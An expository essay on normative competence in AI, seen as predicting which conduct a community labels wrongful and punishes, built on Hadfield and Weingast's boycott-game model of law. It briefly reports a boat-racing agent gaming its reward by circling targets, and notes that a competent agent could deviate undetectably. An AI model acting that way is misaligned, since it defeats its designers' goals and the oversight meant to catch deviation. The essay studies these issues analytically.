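# Normative Competence in AI as Predicting How a Community Classifies Conduct

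## What it means to define normative competence as prediction

One group of researchers in law, economics and computer science defines normative competence as an AI agent's ability to predict which conduct a community will accept and which it will punish, and to adjust its own conduct accordingly. Most of the work comes from Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and her co-authors. It grew out of a game-theoretic model of law that Hadfield built with the political scientist Barry Weingast, and it addresses AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people value. Hadfield starts with a skill that every newcomer to a workplace or a country needs, working out what the people there will and won't put up with, whereas many alignment methods start by asking which values to put into the machine.

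*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a large retailer that tells an AI agent to choose suppliers on price, quality and their record of delivering on time and honouring warranties. With perhaps thousands of suppliers and hundreds of products, constant human supervision would cost too much. The agent then reads a message from a local elected official urging the retailer to stop buying from a supplier who allegedly opposed the official's re-election. Another supplier has won a small claims judgment against the retailer over unpaid bills and wants the money before delivering the current order. The retailer's instructions don't cover whether it would be acceptable to drop the first supplier over politics, or to make the second wait for the money, and for how long.

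The answer depends on small details of the case. If the official were complaining about unfair labour practices, for example, that would be a more respectable reason to drop someone. The answer also varies by community. Suppose a supplier's salesperson sends emails insulting a racial group or a political party. One community would expect the retailer to act on the racial insult and ignore the political one. Another would consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business, and a third would want civility enforced whoever the target is.

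### Labels, institutions and sanctions

Classification is the labelling of an act as acceptable or punishable in a given community. Hadfield and Weingast start from classification rather than "norm" or "rule" because a rule already combines a label with an expectation about what happens to people who ignore it, and they wanted to explain how the two become combined.

A classification institution is the body or shared practice whose labels a community treats as settling what is punishable. The small claims court is a formal one. In an implicit one, nobody announces the labels, so an outsider has to infer them from which tempting acts people reliably avoid and which acts people punish, or ask people in the community. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of honking at a driver who won't let other cars merge. No authority tells people to honk, but everyone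 in the group could say it is the norm. Both kinds of institution can operate in one society. Among the Turkana, pastoralists in Kenya, the elders can classify a new situation but have little or no power to change long-standing customary norms.

A sanction is any penalty that people impose in response to conduct, such as mockery, criticism, exclusion or a fine. It counts as third-party punishment when the people imposing it were not harmed by the conduct. An unpaid supplier that stops delivering to a retailer is retaliating, but other firms that refuse to deal with the retailer because it ignores court judgments are carrying out third-party punishment. The whole approach depends on this kind of punishment. Societies without police have had little else to enforce their rules, and even modern courts depend on many people choosing to comply with their decisions.

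Others may punish the buying agent for paying late, and the agent itself imposes a sanction when it refuses to buy from a firm that flouts the law. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to take part in punishing because they worry that people will have less reason to obey the law if agents widely replace human trading partners and never shun anybody.

### Why instructions run out

The case for prediction starts from the fact that no set of instructions can cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes this point from economics. An employer who wanted to control a worker perfectly would need a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for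 200 dollars may look complete, but it has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop. The parties cannot think of everything, and drafting takes time and money. Some things that matter are impossible to describe unambiguously or to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it once more is known.

In machine learning, the reward function corresponds to the contract. It scores each action in each situation, and designers leave it incomplete for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable, not as engineering mistakes. Stronger rewards can even make the problem worse. Economists have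 argued that paying teachers by test results draws effort away from whatever the tests do not measure, and a buying agent rewarded strongly for low prices would have the same incentive to neglect everything the retailer forgot to mention.

Human contracts work even though they leave terms out, and the 2018 paper uses an example to explain why. A firm pays someone to carry boxes across a room under a contract that doesn't mention vases, and there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore it. Courts and custom supply the missing terms for the worker, who knows that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, dismissal, a bad reputation or shame.

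Adding a rule to spare vases would not solve the robot's problem. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. The human worker relies on common sense about which acts the community will punish. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose instead to give machines the worker's ability to read and predict the community's responses, whatever those are.

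The 2026 essay argues that an agent cannot always look up the answer in law or custom, because general rules leave gaps and ambiguities. Societies set up courts and councils to resolve these, but nobody can always know beforehand how a court or council will decide. Until it does, the agent can only forecast. This argument seems right, and it shows that an agent needs guidance from outside its instructions and that a rulebook will not always provide it, but not that forecasting is better than stopping to ask. In the vase story, the worker can consult a lawyer when the case is hard.

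The comparison between worker and robot also has a weakness, which the 2018 paper acknowledges. Unlike a worker, a robot does not mind losing wages and friends, so external penalties are hard to apply to it. The paper instead proposes imitating shame by designing the system to register a loss whenever it predicts that the community would judge an action wrongful.

### How the wording changed

In 2018, the idea was still a research programme rather than a definition. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called for AI that can "reliably learn, predict, and respond to" a community's normative structure.

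By 2024 the emphasis had moved to institutions. For Sarkar and colleagues, a competent agent recognises which of several candidate institutions a group treats as authoritative, meaning the one whose labels members actually follow when they punish. The retailer's agent receives labels from the official's message, a trade association's code of conduct and the court's judgment, and has to find out which of them other traders act on. It should also be able to disregard a body whose labels nobody follows, even when no other body is issuing any. The definition also requires both the capacity and the incentive to comply and to punish, so an agent that understood the local order perfectly but had no reason to care about it would not qualify.

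Two texts from 2026 set out the current version of this definition. One is Hadfield's "Can AI Be Governed? Only If We Build Normatively Competent AI", the last chapter of *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiley, 2026), a volume of paired debates. According to the summary by its editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, Hadfield claims that developers should put governability at the centre of how they build AI systems. Those systems would need normative competence to be responsive to the human social order, and incentives to respect norms and laws.

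The other is the essay with the buying agent, which credits its definition to Hadfield's chapter. By that definition, a competent agent can "detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviors, and adjust future actions accordingly". Suppose the agent pays the court judgment late, and over the next month several suppliers stop sending quotes. The agent has to recognize that their silence is a sanction and not a coincidence, trace it to the late payment and not, say, to the low prices it has been offering, and pay on time in future.

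That sentence describes learning from feedback and does not use the word "predict". The essay introduces prediction when it explains the purpose of such learning, which is to let a competent agent read a changing environment and forecast both the community's current standards and how they will change. The technical part of the essay then treats competence as the practical ability to predict classification and punishment. It is therefore fair to call the definition prediction-based, though this combines two of the essay's formulations.

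The latest definitions specify where the agent's knowledge must come from. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) defines competence as the ability to discern a community's enforced norms from interaction alone, without relying on what a model absorbed in training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes an ability to infer socially enforced expectations from interaction and adjust behaviour to them. Hadfield is a co-author of both papers. Under these definitions, a model that had memorised a town's business customs during training could predict every label correctly without showing any competence. The restriction makes sense for a test because it separates learning from recall. It matters less to a retailer that only wants the right decision, at least until the customs change.

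### The label, the punishment and the blame

An agent that predicts a community's response to an act could be predicting how the community will label the act, how likely anyone is to punish it, or whether it would deserve blame.

In the case of the unpaid judgment, the chance of punishment can change while the label and the blame stay the same. A court has ordered the retailer to pay, so the label for a long delay is very likely "punishable", and a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would blame the retailer. If the supplier depends on the retailer's business, the chance of punishment may still be small, because the supplier has good reason to keep quiet and no one else may hear of the delay. If the retailer depends on the supplier instead, the chance of punishment is much higher.

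A community can also impose sanctions without a formal label. If a crowd on social media accuses a retailer's long-standing supplier of not paying taxes, customers may punish the retailer for keeping the supplier, even though no court has found the supplier guilty of anything. For Sarkar and colleagues, the central question of competence is whether the agent should then say that the label is "acceptable" and the sanction a mistake, or that the crowd is the institution that counts.

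All the versions use the label, but in different ways. The worker in the 2018 paper avoids the vase because the community will punish breaking it. The robot's built-in loss depends on a predicted judgment of wrongdoing, whether or not punishment would follow. In the 2024 version, a formal institution may announce the label outright, and the agent must infer whose announcements will be backed by sanctions. In the 2026 essay, agents are supposed to predict how the appropriate institutions would classify conduct, then separately predict how likely formal and informal punishment is, and adjust to that risk. In the environment that Li and colleagues built, every violation draws an immediate public sanction, so the label and the punishment coincide and a test cannot show which one an agent has learned.

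Only the 2026 essay explicitly discusses blame that may never be voiced, which it describes using Adam Smith's figure of the impartial spectator. The essay is somewhat inconsistent about where this blame belongs. An early section treats assessing what would merit censure as part of competence. A later one defines competence as anticipating and avoiding sanctions, and assigns the rest to a separate property, normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's classifications even when a violation would probably go unpunished. The essay summarizes the difference this way: "A competent agent is effective, while a compliant agent is trustworthy." The later division is clearer, but it has an uncomfortable consequence, which the essay accepts. A highly competent agent could still deviate in ways that are hard to detect, as it might by withholding the small supplier's money for months.

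These proposals therefore share the idea that competence is accurate classification, but each adds to it. Depending on the version, competence also includes finding the authoritative institution, estimating the chance of punishment, having a reason to comply, or punishing others. An objection to the shared idea may not refute a fuller version, and evidence that a model predicts labels well does not show that it meets the other requirements.

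Other researchers use the term "normative competence" differently. MINT Lab's *lab overview* ties it to the quality of moral reasoning, such as whether a model notices what matters and connects its reasons to its verdict, whatever that verdict is. An agent could do well by that measure and still misjudge what the retailer's community will tolerate. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) is closer to Hadfield because it proposes that agents identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. It also adds contractualist reasoning, roughly the search for terms that everyone affected could reasonably accept, which prediction alone does not require.

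### Fixed preferences and written principles

This literature contrasts its approach with two familiar ways of training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. Constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic, has a model criticise and revise its own answers against a written list of principles. Wynn and colleagues object that both align a model to individuals, or to an aggregate of individuals, rather than to the dynamics of a group. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already distinguished in 2018 between one person's preferences and a community's normative structure, which is a durable pattern that emerges from many people's interactions. Some of what looks like personal preference comes from anticipating how others will react. For example, a retailer's manager may "prefer" to pay court judgments promptly largely because other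 firms shun those who don't.

Written principles raise a different difficulty because they go out of date and leave cases open. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025), a talk on what human societies can teach AI developers, argues that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, because AI systems must adapt as the normative systems around them change. The 2026 essay is milder. It calls the existing methods worth pursuing, and its own proposals include new public institutions that would issue specification documents, example datasets and reward models for training agents. Written guidance therefore still has a place, and the disagreement is over who has the authority to write it and whether an agent deciding about the supplier can still find out what the community would say at that moment.

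## The coordination model of law behind the definition

The definition of normative competence rests on a small mathematical model of trade. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked how a group without police or a state could get its members to avoid conduct that some institution has labelled wrongful. They answered that ordinary people have to punish the same acts at the same time, which they can do only if they all expect an act to get the same label.

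In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a review of the literature, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) write that most social scientists had skipped this question. Many economists and political scientists equate law with whatever a government with a monopoly on force will enforce, which is little use to a country without an effective government. Others treat law as a product of culture but don't explain where the culture comes from. Writers then explain why people obey by assuming either that someone powerful will penalise disobedience or that people naturally like fairness and lawful behaviour. Hadfield and Weingast try to avoid both assumptions with a model in which traders care only about their own profits and nobody can force anyone to do anything.

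### Three axioms

The argument is easiest to follow in Hadfield and Weingast's March 2011 draft, *What is Law?*, which starts with three axioms that an order must satisfy to count as legal.

The first axiom is that behaviour follows a normative classification. People choose acts labelled "not wrongful" more often than acts labelled "wrongful", and the labels express somebody's judgment about what people ought to do. Calling some prices illegal monopolisation is normative, whereas sorting prices by how likely they are to drive out competitors only describes them. The second axiom is that an identifiable entity deliberately chooses the labels. This separates law from customs that grow out of everyday dealings. The third axiom is that wrongful acts carry some penalty. The penalty does not have to come from a government, and even the wrongdoer's own guilt would count.

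The published article reduces the axioms to two criteria: an identifiable institution deliberately supplies the labels, and people forgo wrongful acts to a significant extent because of those labels. Both versions model institutions that choose their labels, such as the English common law, the Archbishop of Hamburg and village custom as the elders articulate it. Later work on AI also counts unarticulated custom as a classification institution, but the model's results apply to such custom only by analogy.

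### The boycott game

Two buyers, A and B, each purchase a good from the same seller in every period, forever. Each buyer pays a price P in advance and values proper delivery at V. Proper delivery costs the seller c. In each period, and for each buyer, the seller has a chance θ of being able to save c by doing something that buyer would regard as a breach, such as delivering late or sending inferior goods. A delivery that a buyer regards as a breach is worth nothing to that buyer. All three traders discount the future by a factor δ, so a profit of 1 next period is worth δ today.

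Hadfield and Weingast use only symbols, but the argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the price is 10, the value 20, the discount factor 0.9 and the chance of an opportunity to cheat 0.3. If the seller cheats at every opportunity, a buyer receives good value seven times in ten, for an expected profit of 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4 per period, compared with 10 if the seller never cheated. Because a profit of 4 is better than none, both buyers keep buying even when they expect the seller to cheat whenever possible.

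Each buyer judges breaches by what Hadfield and Weingast call an idiosyncratic logic, a private way of reasoning that others cannot reproduce with reasonable effort. A manufacturer that has just switched to just-in-time production and keeps almost no stock may consider a delivery two days late a serious breach, while every other customer would consider it minor. The manufacturer's judgment involves weighing many facts in light of its own circumstances, so it is more than a hidden fact that the firm could report. Most earlier models of reputation assumed that everyone agrees on what cheating is, including a well-known model of medieval merchant courts that Weingast wrote with Paul Milgrom and Douglass North. Hadfield and Weingast think this agreement is often missing in practice.

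No outside body can fine the seller. All a buyer can do is stop buying for a period, which means giving up an expected profit of 4. Hadfield and Weingast concentrate on cases where one buyer's boycott is too weak to deter the seller and a joint boycott is strong enough. This holds when

δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

With the example's numbers, deterring a breach takes a boycott by both buyers when the seller's saving from the breach is between about 4.74 and 6.43. If the saving is 5, the seller earns 5 on each honest sale. Losing one buyer for one period then costs the seller 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so cheating still pays, but losing both costs 9, which is more than the saving. If the saving were only 4, losing one buyer would be enough to keep the seller honest. If it were 7, even a joint boycott would fail.

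The retailer that delays paying a court judgment is like the seller, and its suppliers are like the buyers. The retailer may not be bothered much if one small supplier refuses to deliver, but it has more reason to worry if suppliers it has always paid on time refuse as well.

### Why private judgment is not enough

Hadfield and Weingast give two reasons why it would not work for both buyers to boycott whenever either of them feels wronged.

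One problem is that the threat of a boycott is not credible. Once the seller has cheated, the money is gone. Each buyer would lose another 4 by boycotting, and the boycott would not make the seller expect another one, so the buyers do better to accept the loss and keep buying. Game theorists usually make such threats credible by adding punishments for people who fail to punish, then for people who fail to punish them, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast reject this solution, partly because it is hard to say why anyone would follow such a strategy except that everyone else does.

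The other reason is that nobody can carry out the plan, because neither B nor the seller can tell which deliveries are breaches by A's private standards. A could announce each grievance as it arises, but this would not help. To be deterred, the seller has to know before acting which deliveries will set off a boycott, and a seller who can't reproduce A's reasoning can't predict A's announcements.

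The model therefore adds a third-party institution that cannot punish but supplies a common logic. This public system of reasoning labels each possible delivery either "wrongful" or "not wrongful". The label is common knowledge, meaning that all the traders know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

### What each buyer needs from the common logic

A common logic will not match either buyer's private judgment exactly. Of the acts a buyer expects to face and considers wrong, let r be the share that the common logic also labels wrongful. If the seller avoids everything the logic labels wrongful, the buyer's expected profit rises from 4 per period to 4 + 6r, which is 10 when r = 1 and stays at 4 when r = 0.

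The game begins after the seller has made a delivery that at least one available institution would label wrongful. In period 1, A boycotts alone and announces which institution's labels the boycott is based on. In period 2, A boycotts again and B decides whether to join. If B joins, all three expect from then on that A and B will both boycott after any delivery labeled "wrongful", whichever buyer received it.

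Joining costs B the profit of 4 for one period. In return B gains 6r in every later period, a stream worth 54r when discounted to the moment of decision. B therefore joins if r is at least 4/54, or about 7.4 per cent. In general,

r_B ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV).

A has to give up profits in two periods, which together are worth 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, and will get nothing for them if B stays away. If A puts the chance of B's joining at p, the requirement is

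r_A ≥ (1/p) × [(1 − δ²)/δ²] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV).

If A puts the chance that B will join the boycott at 50 per cent (p = 0.5), the boycott is worthwhile for A only if the common logic matches A's judgment in at least about 31.3 per cent of wrongs. If A were certain that B would join, about 16 per cent would be enough. If A put the chance below about 16 per cent, the boycott would not be worthwhile even if the common logic matched A's judgment perfectly.

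These thresholds are low. B will support an institution that ignores more than nine in ten of B's grievances, because B gives up only one period's modest profit and gets indefinite protection against the rest. But the result depends heavily on how patient A and B are. With a discount factor of 0.7, B needs a match of about 29 per cent, and A, at even odds, would need 139 per cent, which is impossible. A community of traders who expect to move on soon might therefore never start supporting the institution.

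The thresholds also reflect only one kind of mismatch. In the draft, Hadfield and Weingast set aside cases in which a delivery is wrongful under the common logic but the buyer thought it was fine, because they assume the other buyer never hears about it. A buyer in the model therefore can't extract money from an honest seller by threatening to have a delivery labelled wrongful. Real courts and trade associations have to deal with such complaints.

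### The equilibrium

The main result is that, when these conditions hold, the boycotts and the seller's good behaviour can form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each trader does the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with the others' strategies. The seller exploits every opportunity until the first joint boycott, then avoids whatever is wrongful under the common logic. Each buyer is prepared to boycott for one period after any such wrongful act, as long as the common logic matches that buyer's own judgment well enough.

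The threat of a boycott is credible because of how the traders interpret a missed one. Each buyer's private judgment can change with circumstances, so buyers can't be sure that the common logic still suits the others. If A keeps buying after the seller has wronged B, B concludes that the logic no longer suits A and that A won't join future boycotts. B then stops boycotting too, since a lone boycott is useless, and the seller goes back to cheating both of them.

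Suppose the common logic matches A's judgment half the time. The order then adds 3 to A's profit in every period, and those future gains are worth 27 today. Skipping a boycott would save A 4 but lose the 27. A therefore punishes a wrong done to B, even without caring about B, because punishing shows the others that A still supports the arrangement.

The published article omits A's solitary first move and describes an order that is already running. Each buyer faces a threshold like B's, but a somewhat stricter one because the other buyer might not join the boycott. Neither version shows that such an order will arise. If neither buyer expects the other to boycott, not boycotting is also stable, since neither gains by starting alone without hope that the other will join.

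The model starts from classification because labels exist before rules in the draft's version of the game. At the beginning, several institutions may already be issuing labels without affecting anyone. One institution's labels become rules once the joint boycott attaches an expected penalty to them.

### Why the common logic has to resemble law

Legal philosophers have long listed features that rules need to count as law or to satisfy the rule of law. Lon Fuller's 1964 list includes generality, clarity, stability and publicity. The usual justifications are that people can't follow rules they can't discover or rely on, and that such features restrain rulers. Hadfield and Weingast derive similar features, which they call legal attributes, from the need to keep buyers willing to take part in punishment. Buyers in their model have no preference for fairness, so any fairness in the labels must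 have another source.

The strongest derivation is that the logic must address both buyers' situations. If the institution labelled deliveries wrongful only when A was the victim, its labels would never match B's judgment, so B would never join and A's boycott would fail. The published article calls this requirement universality and notes that it does not guarantee equal treatment, since the logic could contain one set of rules for A and another for B.

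Generality in the ordinary sense, meaning rules stated in abstract terms that extend to new cases, follows less strictly. The institution doesn't know what B's business will need next year, so labels for a fixed list of past situations would give B little confidence of protection. A principle about late delivery might cover B's case even though nobody had B in mind.

Clarity and uniqueness matter because buyers need to know what a missed boycott means. If every delivery has one label that everybody knows, a buyer who fails to boycott has withdrawn support. If buyers sometimes classify the same delivery differently, B can't tell whether A has given up on the system or just thought the delivery was acceptable. Someone has to make the final decision on hard cases, and Hadfield and Weingast suggest that this is why established legal systems generally have a single supreme court. They conjecture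 that an order could survive some ambiguity if buyers waited for several missed boycotts before drawing conclusions, though each mistake would cost someone a period's profit.

The argument for neutrality is practical. Traders can work out a label for themselves only if the result doesn't depend on who is doing the reasoning, and a judge with a stake in the outcome makes the label harder to predict. For the same reason, A cannot offer A's own judgment as the common standard. Openness matters because each buyer knows things about its own business that the institution does not. The just-in-time manufacturer will trust an institution more if it would hear why a two-day delay is ruinous. The common logic therefore has to be more than a dataset of past decisions.

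This model requires stability over a longer period than most legal theory does. The seller needs the labels to stay the same only from the moment of choosing a delivery until the buyers respond. A buyer who boycotts needs them to last longer, because the buyer gives up something now for protection later. If the common logic matches B's judgment in 20 per cent of wrongs, B gains 1.2 per period and needs five periods to recover the 4 lost in the boycott. B would have no reason to take part if the institution reversed itself every other period.

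These derivations vary in strength, as the published article mostly acknowledges. The model assumes clarity and uniqueness, so its result shows that they are sufficient for the order to work, not that they are necessary. The arguments about abstract rules, neutrality and open hearings are interpretations and conjectures added to the equations. Hadfield and Weingast's 2014 review goes further than the model proves, stating that the equilibrium can be achieved only if the institution has features such as stability, openness, universality and clarity.

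### Where prediction comes in

In the 2011 draft, the traders have to forecast one another's behaviour, but nobody has to predict a label. Everyone can look up how the common logic would classify any delivery, free of charge, and the answers never change.

In the published article, the traders have to predict labels because they cannot see the institution's full reasoning. They see only a public representation of it, such as a series of past decisions or an incomplete set of rules, together with a method for extending them to new cases. From this they work out how the institution would probably classify a delivery it has never considered. Hadfield and Weingast assume that all the traders make the same prediction, although the institution may decide differently when the case comes up.

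The seller needs to predict the label before cutting a corner, and each buyer needs to predict it to decide whether an injury to the other calls for a boycott. The buyers also have to estimate how often the labels will be in their favour in situations nobody has met yet, to decide whether the order is worth supporting. A seller who misjudges the label loses two customers. If A expects "wrongful" and B expects "not wrongful", A boycotts alone, loses 4 and may conclude that B has abandoned the system.

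Each trader has to predict the public label, which may differ from what the injured party feels. Someone who understood B's private standards perfectly but misread the common logic would do badly as either a seller or a fellow punisher. This is why the later work on AI has agents predict a community's labels rather than individual preferences.

The model only partly supports the narrow idea that competence is accurate classification, because its traders also need to know whether others will act on the label. A's willingness to begin depends both on how the logic classifies the delivery and on p, the chance that B will join.

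The published model also lets traders obtain a definitive label from the institution before they act. The mathematics alone therefore requires that all traders expect the same label, but they can either predict it or ask for it. Hadfield and Weingast give practical reasons for wanting reasoning that people can reproduce by themselves. Inquiries cost money and reveal private information, and many traders would overwhelm a single adjudicator. The strength of the model's support for prediction therefore depends on how impractical it is to ask.

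### What the model leaves open

Hadfield and Weingast do not model how a community comes to choose one institution over another. Daryl Levinson makes a similar criticism of game-theoretic accounts of law in general in *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017), a review of books by the legal scholars Frederick Schauer and Richard McAdams. Levinson accepts that game theory can show how obeying the law is compatible with people's broad self-interest. But he argues that it cannot predict the size and shape of cooperative equilibria, so it cannot explain how real legal systems emerge and evolve, or why their institutions take the forms they do.

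The boycott game illustrates the problem, though it was not one of the works under review. In its numerical example, any common logic that matches about a third of A's grievances and a tenth of B's is sufficient. A merchant guild's code and an archbishop's court could both meet that condition while disagreeing about most deliveries, and the equations give no reason to prefer either. Hadfield's *The Problem of Social Order* (2017), a comment on the same two books, argues that where governments are weak or missing, coercion itself exists only if something coordinates punishment by ordinary people and gives them a reason to take part. That may be right, but it does not establish which institution will do the coordinating.

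Levinson's objection damages the model more as an explanation of history than as a guide to building agents. An agent doesn't need to know why a town follows the guild and not the archbishop, as long as it can find out which one the town follows. If theory cannot determine this, the agent has more reason to watch what people in the town punish. The objection does weaken any reassurance that the legal attributes might have offered. Even if the model suggests that neutral and open institutions are more likely to succeed, an agent cannot assume that the labels a community enforces come from one.

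Hadfield and Weingast also draw a harsher conclusion from the model, that a stable order can leave some people unprotected. If there is a third buyer, C, but a boycott by A and B is still enough to deter the seller, the common logic does not need to protect C. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, a stable order could label a delivery wrongful only when the victim belongs to the elite. Protection in this model depends on being useful as a punisher, so C would be protected if, for instance, chance decided which two of the three buyers would deal with the seller next period. A system that predicted the elite's labels perfectly would treat cheating C as acceptable.

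Free riding is a further difficulty in large groups. If one of two buyers stays out of a boycott, everybody notices and the boycott fails. But one supplier among a thousand may quietly keep dealing with a disreputable retailer and assume that the others will punish the retailer. Hadfield and Weingast reply that free riders still take a risk, since others doubt whether the system still has support each time they notice an absence. They expect orders to survive where people decide whether to punish in groups small enough for each person's conduct to be visible, but they have not proved it. They also suspect that free riding helps explain why states took over enforcement. A state that can punish without its citizens' help no longer has to offer them general, open and stable labels, and Hadfield and Weingast wonder whether a regime relying on force alone would still deserve to be called a legal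 order.

### Evidence from the Turkana

The boycott game only proves that something is possible, so it is little evidence of how actual communities behave. Hadfield has looked for evidence among the Turkana pastoralists of Kenya, in *Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana* (Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi, 2024). Anthropologists often explain the spread of useful norms by competition between groups, in which groups with better norms prosper and their norms spread. This process can only act on existing differences between groups, so it can't explain quick changes within one. Hadfield and colleagues propose that competition also favoured certain normative infrastructures, their term for a group's norms about how to classify conduct and enforce the results. The most successful would combine stability with room for new decisions.

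The team presented 202 people with short hypothetical stories to find out what infrastructure the Turkana have and to compare it with legal order, which lets a group change its labels without losing stability. The resemblance seems partial. The Turkana elders are an identifiable body that fills gaps, as the model requires, but they can hardly alter old customs, so they do not deliberately choose most of the labels.

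An earlier study of the Turkana, Mathew (2017), bears more directly on punishment. It also used hypothetical stories, and found that people regard punishment as legitimate when the community has decided on it by consensus and members of a designated group carry it out. They disapprove of anyone who punishes excessively or unjustly. These findings fit the idea that punishers need a shared decision before they act. However, Mathew also found that people want to punish those who fail to do their part in punishing. Hadfield and Weingast left this motive out of their model in favour of signalling support, so the Turkana may have the kind of coordinated system the model describes but maintain it for a different reason.

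Much of the Turkana evidence concerns men who shirk their duties in warfare with other groups, and Singh and Garfield (2022) doubt whether it applies to most wrongs within a group. They studied 444 transgressions among the Mentawai, horticulturalists in Indonesia, and found no evidence of direct third-party punishment. Victims usually demanded payment from the offender, and when the two sides needed a mediator, they often called on a shaman or an elder.

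Hadfield and her co-authors have since widened the idea of third-party punishment to include communities where bystanders merely tolerate retaliation, as long as it matches the shared labels. The Mentawai might qualify under that definition if people let victims collect payment only for recognised wrongs. But widening the definition makes it harder to find a society that would count against the theory. An agent doing business among the Mentawai would still do better to work out what the injured party will demand and what a mediator would consider fair, since it would learn little by waiting for strangers to boycott it.

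## The formal definition, step by step

Unlike the traders in the boycott game, who know the common logic before they trade, an AI agent entering an unfamiliar market doesn't know which acts people there treat as wrong or how they respond to those acts. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell built the formal definition in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay around this uncertainty. The formulas for competence and compliance below are reconstructed from the essay's verbal definitions, so the original notation may differ.

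### Labels, responses and a stable pattern

The setting is a Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared situation called the state. Their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the next state. For the retailer's buying agent, the state might include unpaid bills, stock levels, recent court rulings and which suppliers are still willing to quote.

The classification scheme, C, labels every combination of state and action 0 or 1; here, 1 means impermissible. The label depends on the state, so paying a bill three weeks late can be permissible in general but impermissible once a court has ordered payment. The sanctioning scheme, σ, gives the probability of each response an agent might make to a violation it observes. For example, a supplier might stop delivering half the time and do nothing the other half. The joint policy, π*, describes what everyone does in every state,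 including how they carry out sanctions. If no agent can do better by departing from π* on its own, the essay calls the result a C-σ sanctioning equilibrium.

In the boycott game, C would be the common logic, σ the one-period boycott, and π* the seller's caution together with the buyers' readiness to boycott. Hadfield and Weingast worked out the conditions under which such an order is stable. The 2026 definition instead assumes a stable order, and it would also cover one that protects only an elite.

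The scheme also labels acts that no court or council has considered. It therefore treats gaps in law and custom as the agent's ignorance of a label that already exists. This simplification does little harm when it is clear how a court would rule and the agent just doesn't know, but it fits less well when the judges themselves are undecided.

### An agent that doesn't know the norms

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a single agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It specifies the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, the reward for each action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy picks an action in each state, and the best policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. To find the best policy, an agent must know the rewards and probabilities. A newcomer to a community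 doesn't know them because both depend on the community's norms.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process adds this ignorance to the problem. Let θ stand for the community's whole normative order, (C, σ, π*). The agent starts with a belief b, which gives each possible θ a probability, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The belief then counts as part of the state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the name "hyper-state" for the combination. Every action now has two effects, one on the world and one on what the agent knows. The best value the agent can achieve from state s with belief b is

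V(s, b) = max over a of Σ_θ b(θ) × [R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′)],

where s′ is the next state, including any sanction the agent has just received, and b′ is the belief after seeing s′. The reward R_θ combines the material payoff of an act with the sanctions the agent can expect for it if θ is the true order.

Suppose the buying agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that traders in its market treat paying three weeks late as impermissible. If they do, suppliers punish it half the time by no longer quoting. The agent pays late and nothing happens. Bayes' rule lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. If suppliers had stopped quoting, and never did so for any other reason, the probability would have risen to 1. If they also stopped quoting one time in ten for unrelated reasons, it would have risen only to about 0.70. The agent therefore needs a good estimate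 of how often suppliers stop quoting for unrelated reasons.

Agents can rarely solve such problems exactly. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning under uncertainty, explains that the set of possible beliefs is usually too large to enumerate. One simple approximation is to hold the belief fixed while planning and update it only afterwards. An agent that plans this way ignores what it might learn from an action.

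Standard Bayes-adaptive models also treat θ as unknown but unchanging. This fits poorly with the essay's reason for adopting the framework, which is that democratic norms change. To track those changes, the agent would need θ to include a model of how norms change. Otherwise, accumulated old evidence would make the agent slow to notice a new custom.

### Competence as a shortfall in payoff

Let μ be a distribution over the communities an agent might enter. An agent with policy π_j is ε-normatively competent with respect to μ if it does almost as well, to within ε, as an agent that knows the true θ from the start:

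E_θ∼μ [max_π V_θ(π) − V_θ(π_j)] ≤ ε.

The quantity on the left is close to what *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and other work on Bayesian methods call Bayes regret. A smaller ε means greater competence. A belief about a label matters only when it changes what the agent does, and then only by as much as it changes the payoff, because the formula does not count correct labels.

Suppose an agent faces a one-off choice about an act that would gain it 10. The agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the act is impermissible, and if it is, the community will impose a penalty of 40 with probability 0.5. The expected sanction is 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6, so the act has an expected net gain of 4 and a competent agent does it. If punishment for impermissible acts were certain, the expected sanction would be 12 and a competent agent would refrain, even though its belief that the act is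 impermissible would still be 0.3.

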